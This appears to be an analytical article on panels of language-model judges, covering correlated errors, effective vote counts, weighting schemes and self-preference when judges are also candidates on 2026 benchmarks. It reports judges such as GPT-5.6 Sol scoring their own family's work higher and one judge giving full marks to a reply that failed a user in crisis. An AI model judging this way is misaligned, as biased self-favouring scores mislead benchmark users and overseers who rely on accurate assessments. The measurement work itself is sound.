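The items came from ChaosNLI, a collection of short inference questions, each labeled by 100 people. In two of its three datasets, MNLI and SNLI, a judge reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "a musician is performing" follows from "a man is playing a guitar on a stage". In the third, AlphaNLI, the judge picks the more plausible of two hypotheses. Kohli took 1,000 items from each dataset, with equal shares of low, medium and high human disagreement, and used the most common human label as the reference verdict.

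The nine judges came from seven families: GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, Llama 4 Maverick and Scout, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. On MNLI their errors had a mean correlation of 0.391, which gives

nine judges: 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 votes

three judges: 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.391) = 1.68 votes

The actual average over all possible groups of three judges was 1.69 votes. Five judges were worth 1.96 votes, so the last four of the nine added only 0.22. An unlimited number of judges with this correlation would be worth less than 2.6 votes.

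All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one item. Unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with the 0.02% expected from independent judges.

Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels or adding some randomness to the judges' output left the count between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 1.94, and the panel's accuracy fell from 72.0% to 69.2%.

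Some of these errors may not be mistakes, because a large minority of people sided with the judges. On the 51 items that every judge got wrong, an average of 35% of people had chosen the panel's answer, and on 22 of them no label had a majority. But ambiguity can't explain the whole result. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 votes. People share errors too, though less often. Kohli estimates that ten people were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes, depending on the dataset.

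Some items are hard for every judge, which explains part of the correlation. To allow for this, Kohli simulated judges that voted independently but had the real judges' error rates at each of three levels of difficulty. The simulated panel reached 94.0% on MNLI, 22 points above the real one. Difficulty accounted for only 6.8% of the gap, or 13.5% with ten levels. However, Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed, so shared errors on items that are easy for people but hard for language models still count as evidence of dependence. Whether shared errors come from difficulty or dependence matters little to a benchmark's users, because the panel's verdict is wrong in both cases.

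### GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini

Three of the nine judges come from the same companies as the first FACTS Grounding panel, and GPT-4o is the same model. Their errors were more alike than average:

| Pair | Correlation of errors |
|---|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.603 |
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.588 |
| GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.52 |

The mean is 0.570, so the three judges are worth 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.570), or 1.40 votes. Kohli recommends caution when the effective number is below half the nominal one. This group is below that threshold at 47%, while an average group of three is above it at 56%.

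Claude was wrong on 317 items and Gemini on 324. If their errors were independent, both would have been wrong on about 103 items. The correlation of 0.603 implies that both were wrong on about 234, which is nearly three quarters of the items Claude got wrong.

Choosing judges from different families did not help much here. The two GPT models had a correlation of 0.437 and the two Llama models 0.435, only 0.047 above the average for judges from different families. The three most similar pairs each combined judges from different families. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each of the seven families, the effective number of votes fell to 1.93, below the average of 2.09 for groups of seven. The best judges tend to fail on the same hard items.

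But two same-family pairs are weak evidence. *SynthAVE* (2026) has many more such pairs, from 21 judge configurations used to check product data for online shops. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them, and by Kohli's formula the 21 configurations were worth about 2.6 independent votes. Adding a new family therefore helped more than adding a new prompt for a family already on the panel, although errors were far from independent even across families.

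Asking the same model several times adds the least. In a July 2026 audit of jury size, Yang and colleagues had Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, choose between pairs of answers designed to mislead judges. It was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with the majority of three and 48.2% with the majority of five. The errors in Qwen's repeated votes were correlated at 0.94 to 0.97, so five votes were worth barely more than one. For larger MiniMax models, the correlations were 0.66 to 0.71. Yang and colleagues predicted the accuracy of these panels to within 2 percentage points by assuming that a model has a different chance of being right on each item, often close to 0 or 1. Repeating a question can't help much if the model is almost sure to answer it the same way. Panels that mixed model families also did worse than independent judges would have.

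### The panel against its best member

Kohli also compared the panel's majority vote with its most accurate judge. In RewardBench, the fourth test, the judge chooses the better of two answers to a prompt. The figures are percentages of items judged correctly.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Panel of nine | 72.0 | 77.7 | 88.7 | 92.7 |
| Best single judge | 71.8 | 84.2 | 91.2 | 95.5 |
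| Independent judges, simulated | 94.0 | 91.7 | 96.3 | 99.5 |

The panel beat the best single judge by 0.2 points on MNLI, which is within the margin of error, and clearly lost to the best judge on the other three benchmarks. But as with Cohere's 2024 panel of three small models, you need reference verdicts to know which judge is best. Qwen was best on MNLI and Claude on RewardBench. The nine judges averaged 67.5% accuracy on MNLI, so the panel did 4.5 points better than a judge picked at random would on average.

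Removing any one of six judges from the panel of nine raised its accuracy on MNLI. Removing Gemini raised it most, by 1.3 points, even though Gemini was not a bad judge. Its votes mostly repeated those of Claude and GPT-4o.

Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, repeated the measurement with 32 judges on the same three inference datasets. Their panel was worth 1.97 to 2.23 votes, slightly less than Kohli's panel of nine. They also tried a more generous measure, which uses the full split of people's labels instead of only the most common label. It counts how many randomly chosen people would be needed to match that split as closely as the panel does. The panel was worth 2.3, 3.4 and 3.75 people by this measure, and doubling it to 64 judges would add at most 0.12.

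Choosing judges for their differences worked better than adding more judges. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate models and replaced one or two of the top six with models ranked between 15th and 32nd. Accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points, because the models they removed had largely duplicated one another. They picked these panels using human labels for the same items they measured accuracy on, so the gain on new items could be smaller.

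### Do the results carry over to long answers?

Kohli's inference items are a sentence or two long, and the judge answers each with a single label. Judges can make mistakes at more points in a long answer, so their errors might overlap less. But a long answer also gives habits the judges share, such as trusting a confident tone, more chances to affect their verdicts.

In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested a panel of GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on texts that people had graded criterion by criterion. The panel's verdict was the median, or the majority for yes-or-no criteria. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each verdict matched the human one, for four of their nine collections. The average column includes a few items that are left out of the other two columns.

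| Text | Average of the three judges | Best of the three | Panel |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Medical replies (HealthBench) | 75.5 | 79.6 | 77.4 |
| Explanations (LFQA) | 68.0 | 71.5 | 69.5 |
| Assistant replies (HelpSteer2) | 46.9 | 54.4 | 46.4 |
| Essays by learners of English (ELLIPSE) | 19.6 | 29.9 | 17.1 |

The panel did not beat its best member on any of the nine collections, but it beat the average judge by 1.9 points on the medical replies and 1.5 points on the explanations. The result for assistant replies is less informative than it appears, because always guessing the most common grade would have scored 60%.

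The shared error is clearest in the essays. Human graders put 36% of their grades in the top two of five levels, but none of the three judges put more than about 4% there. All three were too severe, so their median was too. Nearly half of the human grades fell halfway between two levels and were rounded up, which exaggerates the gap but doesn't account for it.

Rao and Callison-Burch also took 12 of the most confident errors that Jev, a classifier that returns a probability for each permitted verdict and writes no text, made on the medical replies. They checked how the three language models had judged the same items. Of the 36 verdicts, 32 repeated Jev's mistake, compared with 10 expected if the errors were independent. The physicians had been unanimous on 11 of the 12 items, so disagreement among the experts can't explain this. The sample is small, but it suggests that Kohli's result is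 not limited to short texts.

### Where pooling does help

Other studies report large gains from panels. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten models rate about 500 sentences for positive or negative feeling and about 500 others for toxicity. They varied the prompt and the rating scale, which gave 120 versions of a single judge. For each version they calculated the bias, meaning how far its average rating lay above or below the average human rating on a scale from 1 to 7. Averaging three judges built on different models reduced the typical size of this bias by 37.0% for feeling and 34.6% for toxicity. Adding a second judge helped most, and adding more than three brought little further gain.

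If the judges' biases were independent and centred on zero, averaging three judges would reduce the typical bias by 1 − 1/√3, or 42%. The measured reductions are close to that, equivalent to averaging roughly 2.5 and 2.3 independent judges. But the judges in these groups could also differ in prompt and rating scale. When all three used the same prompt and scale, as on most benchmarks, the reductions were 27.9% and 18.6%, equivalent to about 1.9 and 1.5 independent judges.

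This does not contradict Kohli. Kohli counted errors on individual items, while bias here means a judge's average error over all the sentences. Some models consistently rated too high and others too low, so averaging their ratings cancels the biases. A judge that rates half the sentences one point too high and the other half one point too low has no bias, but a panel of three such judges is no more accurate than one of them if they all make the same errors on the same sentences.

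The gains from learned weights look harder to reconcile with Kohli's results. Kohli tested whether more sophisticated ways of combining the nine votes could close the gap to the simulated independent judges. One method, Dawid–Skene, estimates each judge's error rates from the pattern of agreement, without reference verdicts. Another weights each judge by its accuracy. The best result from either method was on AlphaNLI, where Dawid–Skene raised accuracy from 88.7% to 89.5%, closing 11% of the gap to the simulated judges' 96.3%. A third method, which set the weights using the correlations between judges, closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a plain majority on AlphaNLI.

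Yet in Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), *Who Judges the Judge?*, weighting made a clear difference. The method, Jury-on-Demand, trains a small program for each of ten judges to predict whether that judge's score will be close to a human's, based on features such as the answer's length, complexity and topic. For each new answer, it selects the judges predicted to be most reliable and weights their scores by those predictions. On the task of checking whether answers were grounded in retrieved documents, agreement with the human ranking, measured by Kendall's tau, was as follows:

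| Method | Kendall's tau |
|---|---:|
| Plain average of ten judges | 0.58 |
| Best single judge | 0.63 |
| Fixed weights learned from human scores | 0.65 |
| Jury-on-Demand | 0.68 |

In the first two rows, the plain average did worse than the best judge, which is consistent with Kohli. Most of the improvement over the plain average came from fixed weights, and choosing judges separately for each answer added the last 0.03. The ten judges ranged from Gemini 2.5 Pro to a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, so giving the weak ones less weight could improve the result a lot.

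Kohli's judges were closer in ability. On MNLI their accuracies ran from 64% to 72%, so weights proportional to accuracy are almost equal. Relying on a single judge could have done better on some tests, since giving Claude the only vote on RewardBench would have closed 41% of the gap and using only the best judge on SNLI would have closed 46%. The 11% therefore applies only to the methods Kohli tried, and other weightings could close more of the gap.

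Jury-on-Demand also uses the answer itself, while Kohli's methods used only the votes. The extra information could help, since at least one of Kohli's nine judges was right on 94.9% of the MNLI items. But learning which judge to believe requires human scores for similar answers, and Jury-on-Demand did worse on longer answers, which most need a judge.

Judges can also become more independent if they see different material. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) used one model to identify speakers in recordings of council meetings three times, with different examples or stretches of audio each time. A majority vote of the three runs was right 87.7% of the time, more often than any single run.

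### A bonus for one family, an error for everyone

The additive model from the FACTS calculation needs one more term to cover shared errors. If s is the number of points that all three judges wrongly add to a candidate's score, then the panel's mean for a candidate from a judge's family is

quality + average leniency + b/3 + s

A three-judge panel removes two thirds of the self-preference bonus b but none of the shared error s, because every judge makes that error. Neither result depends on the effective number of votes, so both hold even for a panel worth 1.4 votes.

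In a majority vote of three, a judge's vote decides the result only when the other two split. Correlated judges split less often, so each has fewer chances to tip the result towards its own answers. If two judges each pass 80% of answers, they split on 32% of them when their votes are independent, but on only 14% when their votes have a correlation of 0.57. Correlation can therefore reduce self-preference further, though it also makes the panel less able to correct a mistake.

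Like leniency, s would not change the ranking if it were the same for every candidate. But if all three judges overlook invented statistics and notice invented quotations, a model that tends to invent statistics will rank too high. This happens whichever company made the model, so dropping that company's judge won't help.

Self-preference makes judges disagree, so the published FACTS scores were enough to estimate it. Shared errors are harder to detect because the judges agree, and their scores can look the same as when all three are correct. Finding these errors requires human labels, a program that checks the answers, or errors planted in advance.

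The second half of the study by Vaugrante and Hagendorff shows how easily such an error can go unnoticed. Their judges marked 600 answers by Gemini 3.1 Pro to difficult exam questions, with the correct answer supplied. Gemini 3.7 Flash stood out because 97% of its mistakes were wrong answers that it had passed. This could be a preference for its own model family or general leniency, and it's impossible to tell which from one model's answers. The researchers took a verdict as correct when at least 90% of the judges' versions agreed on it, as they did for 553 of the 600 answers. Any mistake that nearly all the judges shared therefore counted as correct in their average accuracy of 96.5%.

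## Panels of 2026 whose judges also compete

Several benchmarks from 2026 publish every judge's scores, so readers can check them for self-preference. In one, a single judge, itself a candidate, decided first place.

### How one judge decided first place

In August 2026 the company K-Dense tested nine models on real requests that scientists had sent to its research assistant. For *K-Bench*, it drew 200 sessions at random and kept only the user's first message and attached files. It then dropped 22 requests that at least one model had refused. The remaining 178 requests, which had no reference answers, gave 1,602 runs.

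The three judges were GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI, Grok 4.5 from xAI and Qwen3.8 Max from Alibaba. They opened the files each run had produced and gave the run an overall grade from 0 to 10, where 8 meant that a scientist would accept the work with minor edits. Sol and Grok were also candidates. K-Dense removed model names from everything the judges saw and withheld the price per token, which could have identified the developer.

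The table shows the top five candidates, with each judge's score for itself in bold.

| Candidate | Sol as judge | Qwen as judge | Grok as judge | Mean |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | **7.90** | 8.20 | 8.01 | 8.04 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 6.40 | 8.29 | 8.15 | 7.61 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 7.17 | 7.71 | 7.49 | 7.46 |
| Kimi K3 | 6.15 | 7.81 | 7.54 | 7.17 |
| Grok 4.5 | 6.15 | 7.46 | **7.26** | 6.96 |

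Only Sol ranks Sol first. Qwen and Grok put Claude Opus 5 ahead by 0.09 and 0.14 points, but Sol puts itself ahead by 1.50, so its lead in the mean is

(1.50 − 0.09 − 0.14) / 3 = 0.42

The 95% interval for this lead, 0.20 to 0.64, excludes zero, but it accounts only for the choice of requests, not the choice of judges. *K-Bench* therefore treats first place as unresolved.

The winner depends on how the judges' verdicts are pooled. The median of the three judges' averages puts Opus 5 first, 8.15 to 8.01. The judges also recorded whether each run would satisfy the scientist without follow-up. By majority vote, Opus 5 succeeded on 75% of the requests and Sol on 71%. When all three judges had to agree, Sol succeeded on 56% and Opus 5 on 23%. Under that rule a single judge can fail a run, and Sol was by far the strictest judge. Of the 335 cases in which exactly one judge rejected a run, Sol was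 that judge in 311.

Yet the judges agreed closely on the order of all nine models. Kendall's W, which ranges from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings), was 0.955. The models' mean scores ran from 2.78 to 8.04, a range wide enough that even a badly biased judge would get most of the order right.

### Comparing a judge with its peers

*K-Bench* measures a judge's self-preference by comparing how far the judge places itself above the other candidates with how far the other judges place it above those candidates.

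self-preference = (judge's score for itself − judge's average for the others) − (peers' score for the judge − peers' average for the others)

Sol: (7.90 − 5.06) − (8.10 − 6.09) = 0.83

Grok: (7.26 − 6.11) − (6.80 − 5.76) = 0.11

As in the Alder and Birch subtraction, severity and quality cancel.

However, Grok's peers include Sol, which inflates the average for "the others" by favouring itself. With Qwen as the only peer, Grok's self-preference is −0.06, so there is no sign that Grok favoured itself. Sol's self-preference is 0.80 on the same measure.

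Sol's 0.83 is probably too low. The next table shows how far Sol's score for each candidate was below the mean of the other two judges' scores.

| Candidate | Sol's score minus the other judges' mean |
|---|---:|
| Claude Opus 5 | −1.82 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | −1.56 |
| Kimi K3 | −1.53 |
| Grok 4.5 | −1.21 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | −0.77 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | −0.55 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −0.43 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.37 |
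| GPT-5.6 Sol | −0.21 |

Apart from Sol and Luna, the models with small differences are the weakest ones. Their answers already score 3 or 4, which leaves a strict judge less room to mark them down, so including them understates how severely Sol usually judges good work. Sol marked down the four strongest unrelated candidates by 1.53 points on average. Relative to them, it gave itself a bonus of about 1.3 points.

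Luna, a much cheaper model from the same GPT-5.6 family, got a bonus of 1.1 by the same comparison. Sol ranked Luna second of the nine, while Qwen and Grok both ranked it fourth, behind Kimi K3. It ranks third on the mean. *K-Bench* calls Luna's position the least trustworthy number in the study. Excluding only Sol's scores for itself would leave Luna's whole advantage in place.

Sol may also just have different standards from the other judges. Judges could tag a run for overclaiming if the answer overstated what the model did. This tag appears on 33% of the assessments of Opus 5, 10% of those of Luna and 6% of those of Sol. A judge that marked answers down more for overclaiming than the other judges did would favour the two GPT models even without recognising them. But Sol wrote a third of all the assessments, so nearly every tag on Opus 5 could have come from Sol.

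Measurements that need no judge are also inconclusive. Sol fetched web pages in 66% of its runs and Opus 5 in 40%, which may have made Sol's claims better supported. But Sol left no output file in 37% of its runs, compared with 17% for Opus 5.

### Favour within a sound ranking

*GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) compared judges' rankings of customer-service agents with a better standard, the agents' success on retail and airline tasks. Success depended mostly on a program's checks, such as whether the agent left the company's database in the right state. Judges favoured agents from their own model family by 0.75 points on a seven-point scale. Even so, four judges' rankings correlated at 0.84 to 0.94 with the ranking by success.

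The 25 agents varied widely in ability, as the candidates in *K-Bench* did. When two agents' success rates were far apart, the main judge, Claude Opus 4.8, preferred the less successful one in under 1% of pairs. When the rates were within 10 percentage points of each other, it did so in 31% of pairs. Family preference can't account for all of these errors, since noise alone will reverse some close pairs. GPT-5.5, from another company, got 39% of the close pairs wrong. But a bonus of 0.75 points could also reverse the most results among close pairs, which are the comparisons that matter to someone choosing between two good models.

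### Why unequal bonuses don't cancel

Averaging the scores of three judges reduces any difference between their self-preference bonuses to a third. In *K-Bench*, Sol's bonus was about 1.3 points and Grok's was about zero, so Sol kept an advantage of roughly 0.4 points over Grok in the averaged scores.

The panel in *aipsy-judge* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) looks still more lopsided. GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each wrote 1,000 replies to scripted users seeking mental-health support, companionship or coaching. All three models then graded all 3,000 replies for psychological safety, from 0 to 5. Gemini gave its own replies 0.99 points more than the other two judges did, while GPT and Claude each gave their own 0.12 points less. If these gaps came only from judges treating their own replies differently, averaging the three judges' scores would raise Gemini's score by 0.33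 points and lower the other two by 0.04, giving Gemini an advantage of 0.37.

However, the gaps also reflect how lenient each judge is in general. Gemini gave all the replies an average of 4.56, compared with 4.05 from GPT and 3.67 from Claude. Its average was therefore 0.70 points above the mean of the other two. Since its lead was 0.99 on the third of the replies that it wrote, it must have been about 0.56 on the rest. The same calculation for the other judges gives the comparison that *K-Bench* uses, where each figure is a judge's average minus that of the other two.

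| Judge | On its own replies | On the other models' replies | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.99 | +0.56 | +0.43 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | −0.12 | −0.04 | −0.08 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.12 | −0.89 | +0.77 |

After this adjustment, Claude shows the strongest self-preference. Keeman and Keeman describe its −0.12 as mild self-criticism, but Claude was far harsher on the other models. Part of the 0.77 may come from Claude scoring weak replies harshly, because it gave Gemini's replies, which the other judges also scored low, an average of only 2.68. Either way, the bonuses are unequal, so the mean favours some of the three models over others, and which model gains most depends on how one adjusts for leniency.

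A judge's leniency cancels out when models are ranked, but it matters when a score has to clear a fixed threshold. In *K-Bench*, where the acceptable score is 8, two models reach it according to Qwen and Grok, none according to Sol, and one according to the mean. Leniency is more serious in safety testing. In one conversation, a user was in immediate danger of self-harm, and the model replied warmly but did not direct the user to urgent help. Gemini gave the reply full marks for crisis handling, which helped lift the panel's average above 3 out of 5.

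Keeman and Keeman replaced the plain average with judge weights that vary by criterion. Gemini's weight fell to between 10% and 15% on the safety criteria, and Claude's rose to 60% on empathy. On 173 replies that a psychologist had also graded, the panel's average error on empathy fell from 0.21 points too high to 0.01. This is weak evidence, because the psychologist's grades had guided the choice of weights and the psychologist had helped design the test. Under the new weights, 60% of any bonus that Claude gives itself on empathy enters the panel's score, compared with a third under the plain average.

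### Leaving out related judges

In *VibeVideoBench*, Diao, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked nine AI agents to make 239 videos by writing code. Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 3.8 Flash each judged every video in full. In place of a third judge, GPT-5.6 Sol assessed still frames and a Qwen model assessed the sound. Argon, Flash and Sol also competed. On a scale from 1 to 5, Flash favoured its own videos by 0.18 points and Sol by 0.22. Argon favoured its own by 0.03, which could be chance. Sol has therefore favoured itself on two quite different benchmarks, though by much less on this one.

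With missing videos counted as zero, GPT-6 Astra came first with 4.109 and Claude Opus 5.5 second with 4.074. To test whether family preference had decided this order, Diao and colleagues dropped every judge from a candidate's own family. Astra lost the scores from Sol and its Qwen partner, which were more lenient than average, and its mean fell to 4.02, below that of Opus 5.5. As in the FACTS calculation, dropping a judge changed the ranking only because the judges differed in leniency. When the researchers shifted each judge's scores to offset its average leniency, all nine agents returned to their original order, but Astra's lead shrank from 0.035 to 0.018.

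A simpler check for this pair is to compare Astra and Opus 5.5 using only the scores from the two Gemini judges, which are unrelated to either agent. Both agents then have the same judges, so their scores need no adjustment for leniency. Opus 5.5 leads by less than 0.01 points, which is a tie. People who compared the finished videos without knowing which agent had made them rated Astra slightly higher.

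The adjustment is uncertain because Argon's leniency varied by candidate. It scored Astra and Opus 5.5 about 0.24 points lower than the other judges did, but Sol 0.67 points lower. A single shift for all candidates can't correct both gaps. Dropping family judges also left the two Gemini agents with scores from only Sol and its partner, so no other judge could offset that pair's preferences.

*Re-Search* avoided the leniency problem by measuring a change in scores. In its game, a model tries to work out a published paper's main idea by asking yes-or-no questions, and three judges grade its guess from 1 to 10. One experiment gave the models a list of possible approaches that either included the right idea or had a decoy in its place. The researchers calculated each model's gain from having the right idea on the list, then recalculated it without judges from the model's own family. No gain changed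 by more than 0.08 points, and the order of the six gains stayed the same.

The same judges score a model under both conditions, so comparing the conditions cancels out each judge's general leniency and any constant bonus it gives its own family. The result is therefore good evidence about what helps a model, but weak evidence about which model is best. For example, the Qwen judge's scores, measured relative to the other judges' scores, were 0.17 points higher for its own family than for other models, yet it still ranked that family last of the six.

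### What the remedies cost and what they miss

| Remedy | Extra cost | What it leaves uncorrected |
|---|---|---|
| Use only outside judges | Little, but it may rule out the best judges | Hidden ties between models; errors that all judges share |
| Add neutral judges | A full set of judgments for each one | Part of the bonus, if the panel uses a mean |
| Drop related judges and adjust for leniency | Some calculation | Leniency that varies by candidate; more noise from using fewer judges |
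| Publish every judge's scores | Almost none | All of the bias, until someone reworks the scores |

Outside judges are hard to find for a benchmark that tests most of the leading models. The nine candidates in *K-Bench* came from seven companies, and Qwen was the only judge on the panel from a company without a candidate. Even Qwen may not be neutral towards Opus 5, given Anthropic's accusation against Alibaba, Qwen's developer, though Grok preferred Opus 5 slightly more than Qwen did.

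Judges with no stake in the result can still judge poorly. In *GAUGE*, three people rated 150 conversations without knowing which agent had taken part. The agent had failed the customer's task in 57.5% of the conversations they rated as satisfying and in 57.3% of the whole sample, so their satisfaction ratings didn't help predict whether the agent had succeeded.

Adding a few neutral judges is affordable. Judging in *K-Bench* cost $997, or about $330 per judge, compared with $3,649 to run the nine candidates. *K-Bench* proposes excluding candidates from the panel or adding enough neutral judges that biased ones can't form a majority. But when scores are averaged, a biased minority can still decide the result. Qwen and Grok both preferred Opus 5 for first place, but Sol's 1.50-point preference the other way outweighed theirs. If further judges preferred Opus 5 by as little as Qwen and Grok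 did, it would take about 14 judges, including those two, to outweigh Sol. The 12 extra judges would cost more than running the candidates. If the panel used the median instead of the mean, Qwen and Grok would outweigh Sol without any extra judges.

Dropping related judges is easy, but the adjustment for leniency can decide the winner. If Sol's scores for itself are left out of *K-Bench* and its severity is estimated from all seven unrelated candidates, its corrected mean is 7.73, still ahead of Opus 5 at 7.61. If the estimate uses only the four strongest candidates, Sol gets 7.60 and finishes just behind. The second estimate is more relevant to a strong model, but a difference of 0.02 points is too small to establish a winner.

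Publishing every judge's scores, which the second version of FACTS Grounding did not do, makes all of these checks possible. K-Dense plans to release the scores from *K-Bench* but not the requests or the models' work, which contain users' material. With only the scores, other researchers will be able to reweight or drop the three judges but not add a fourth.
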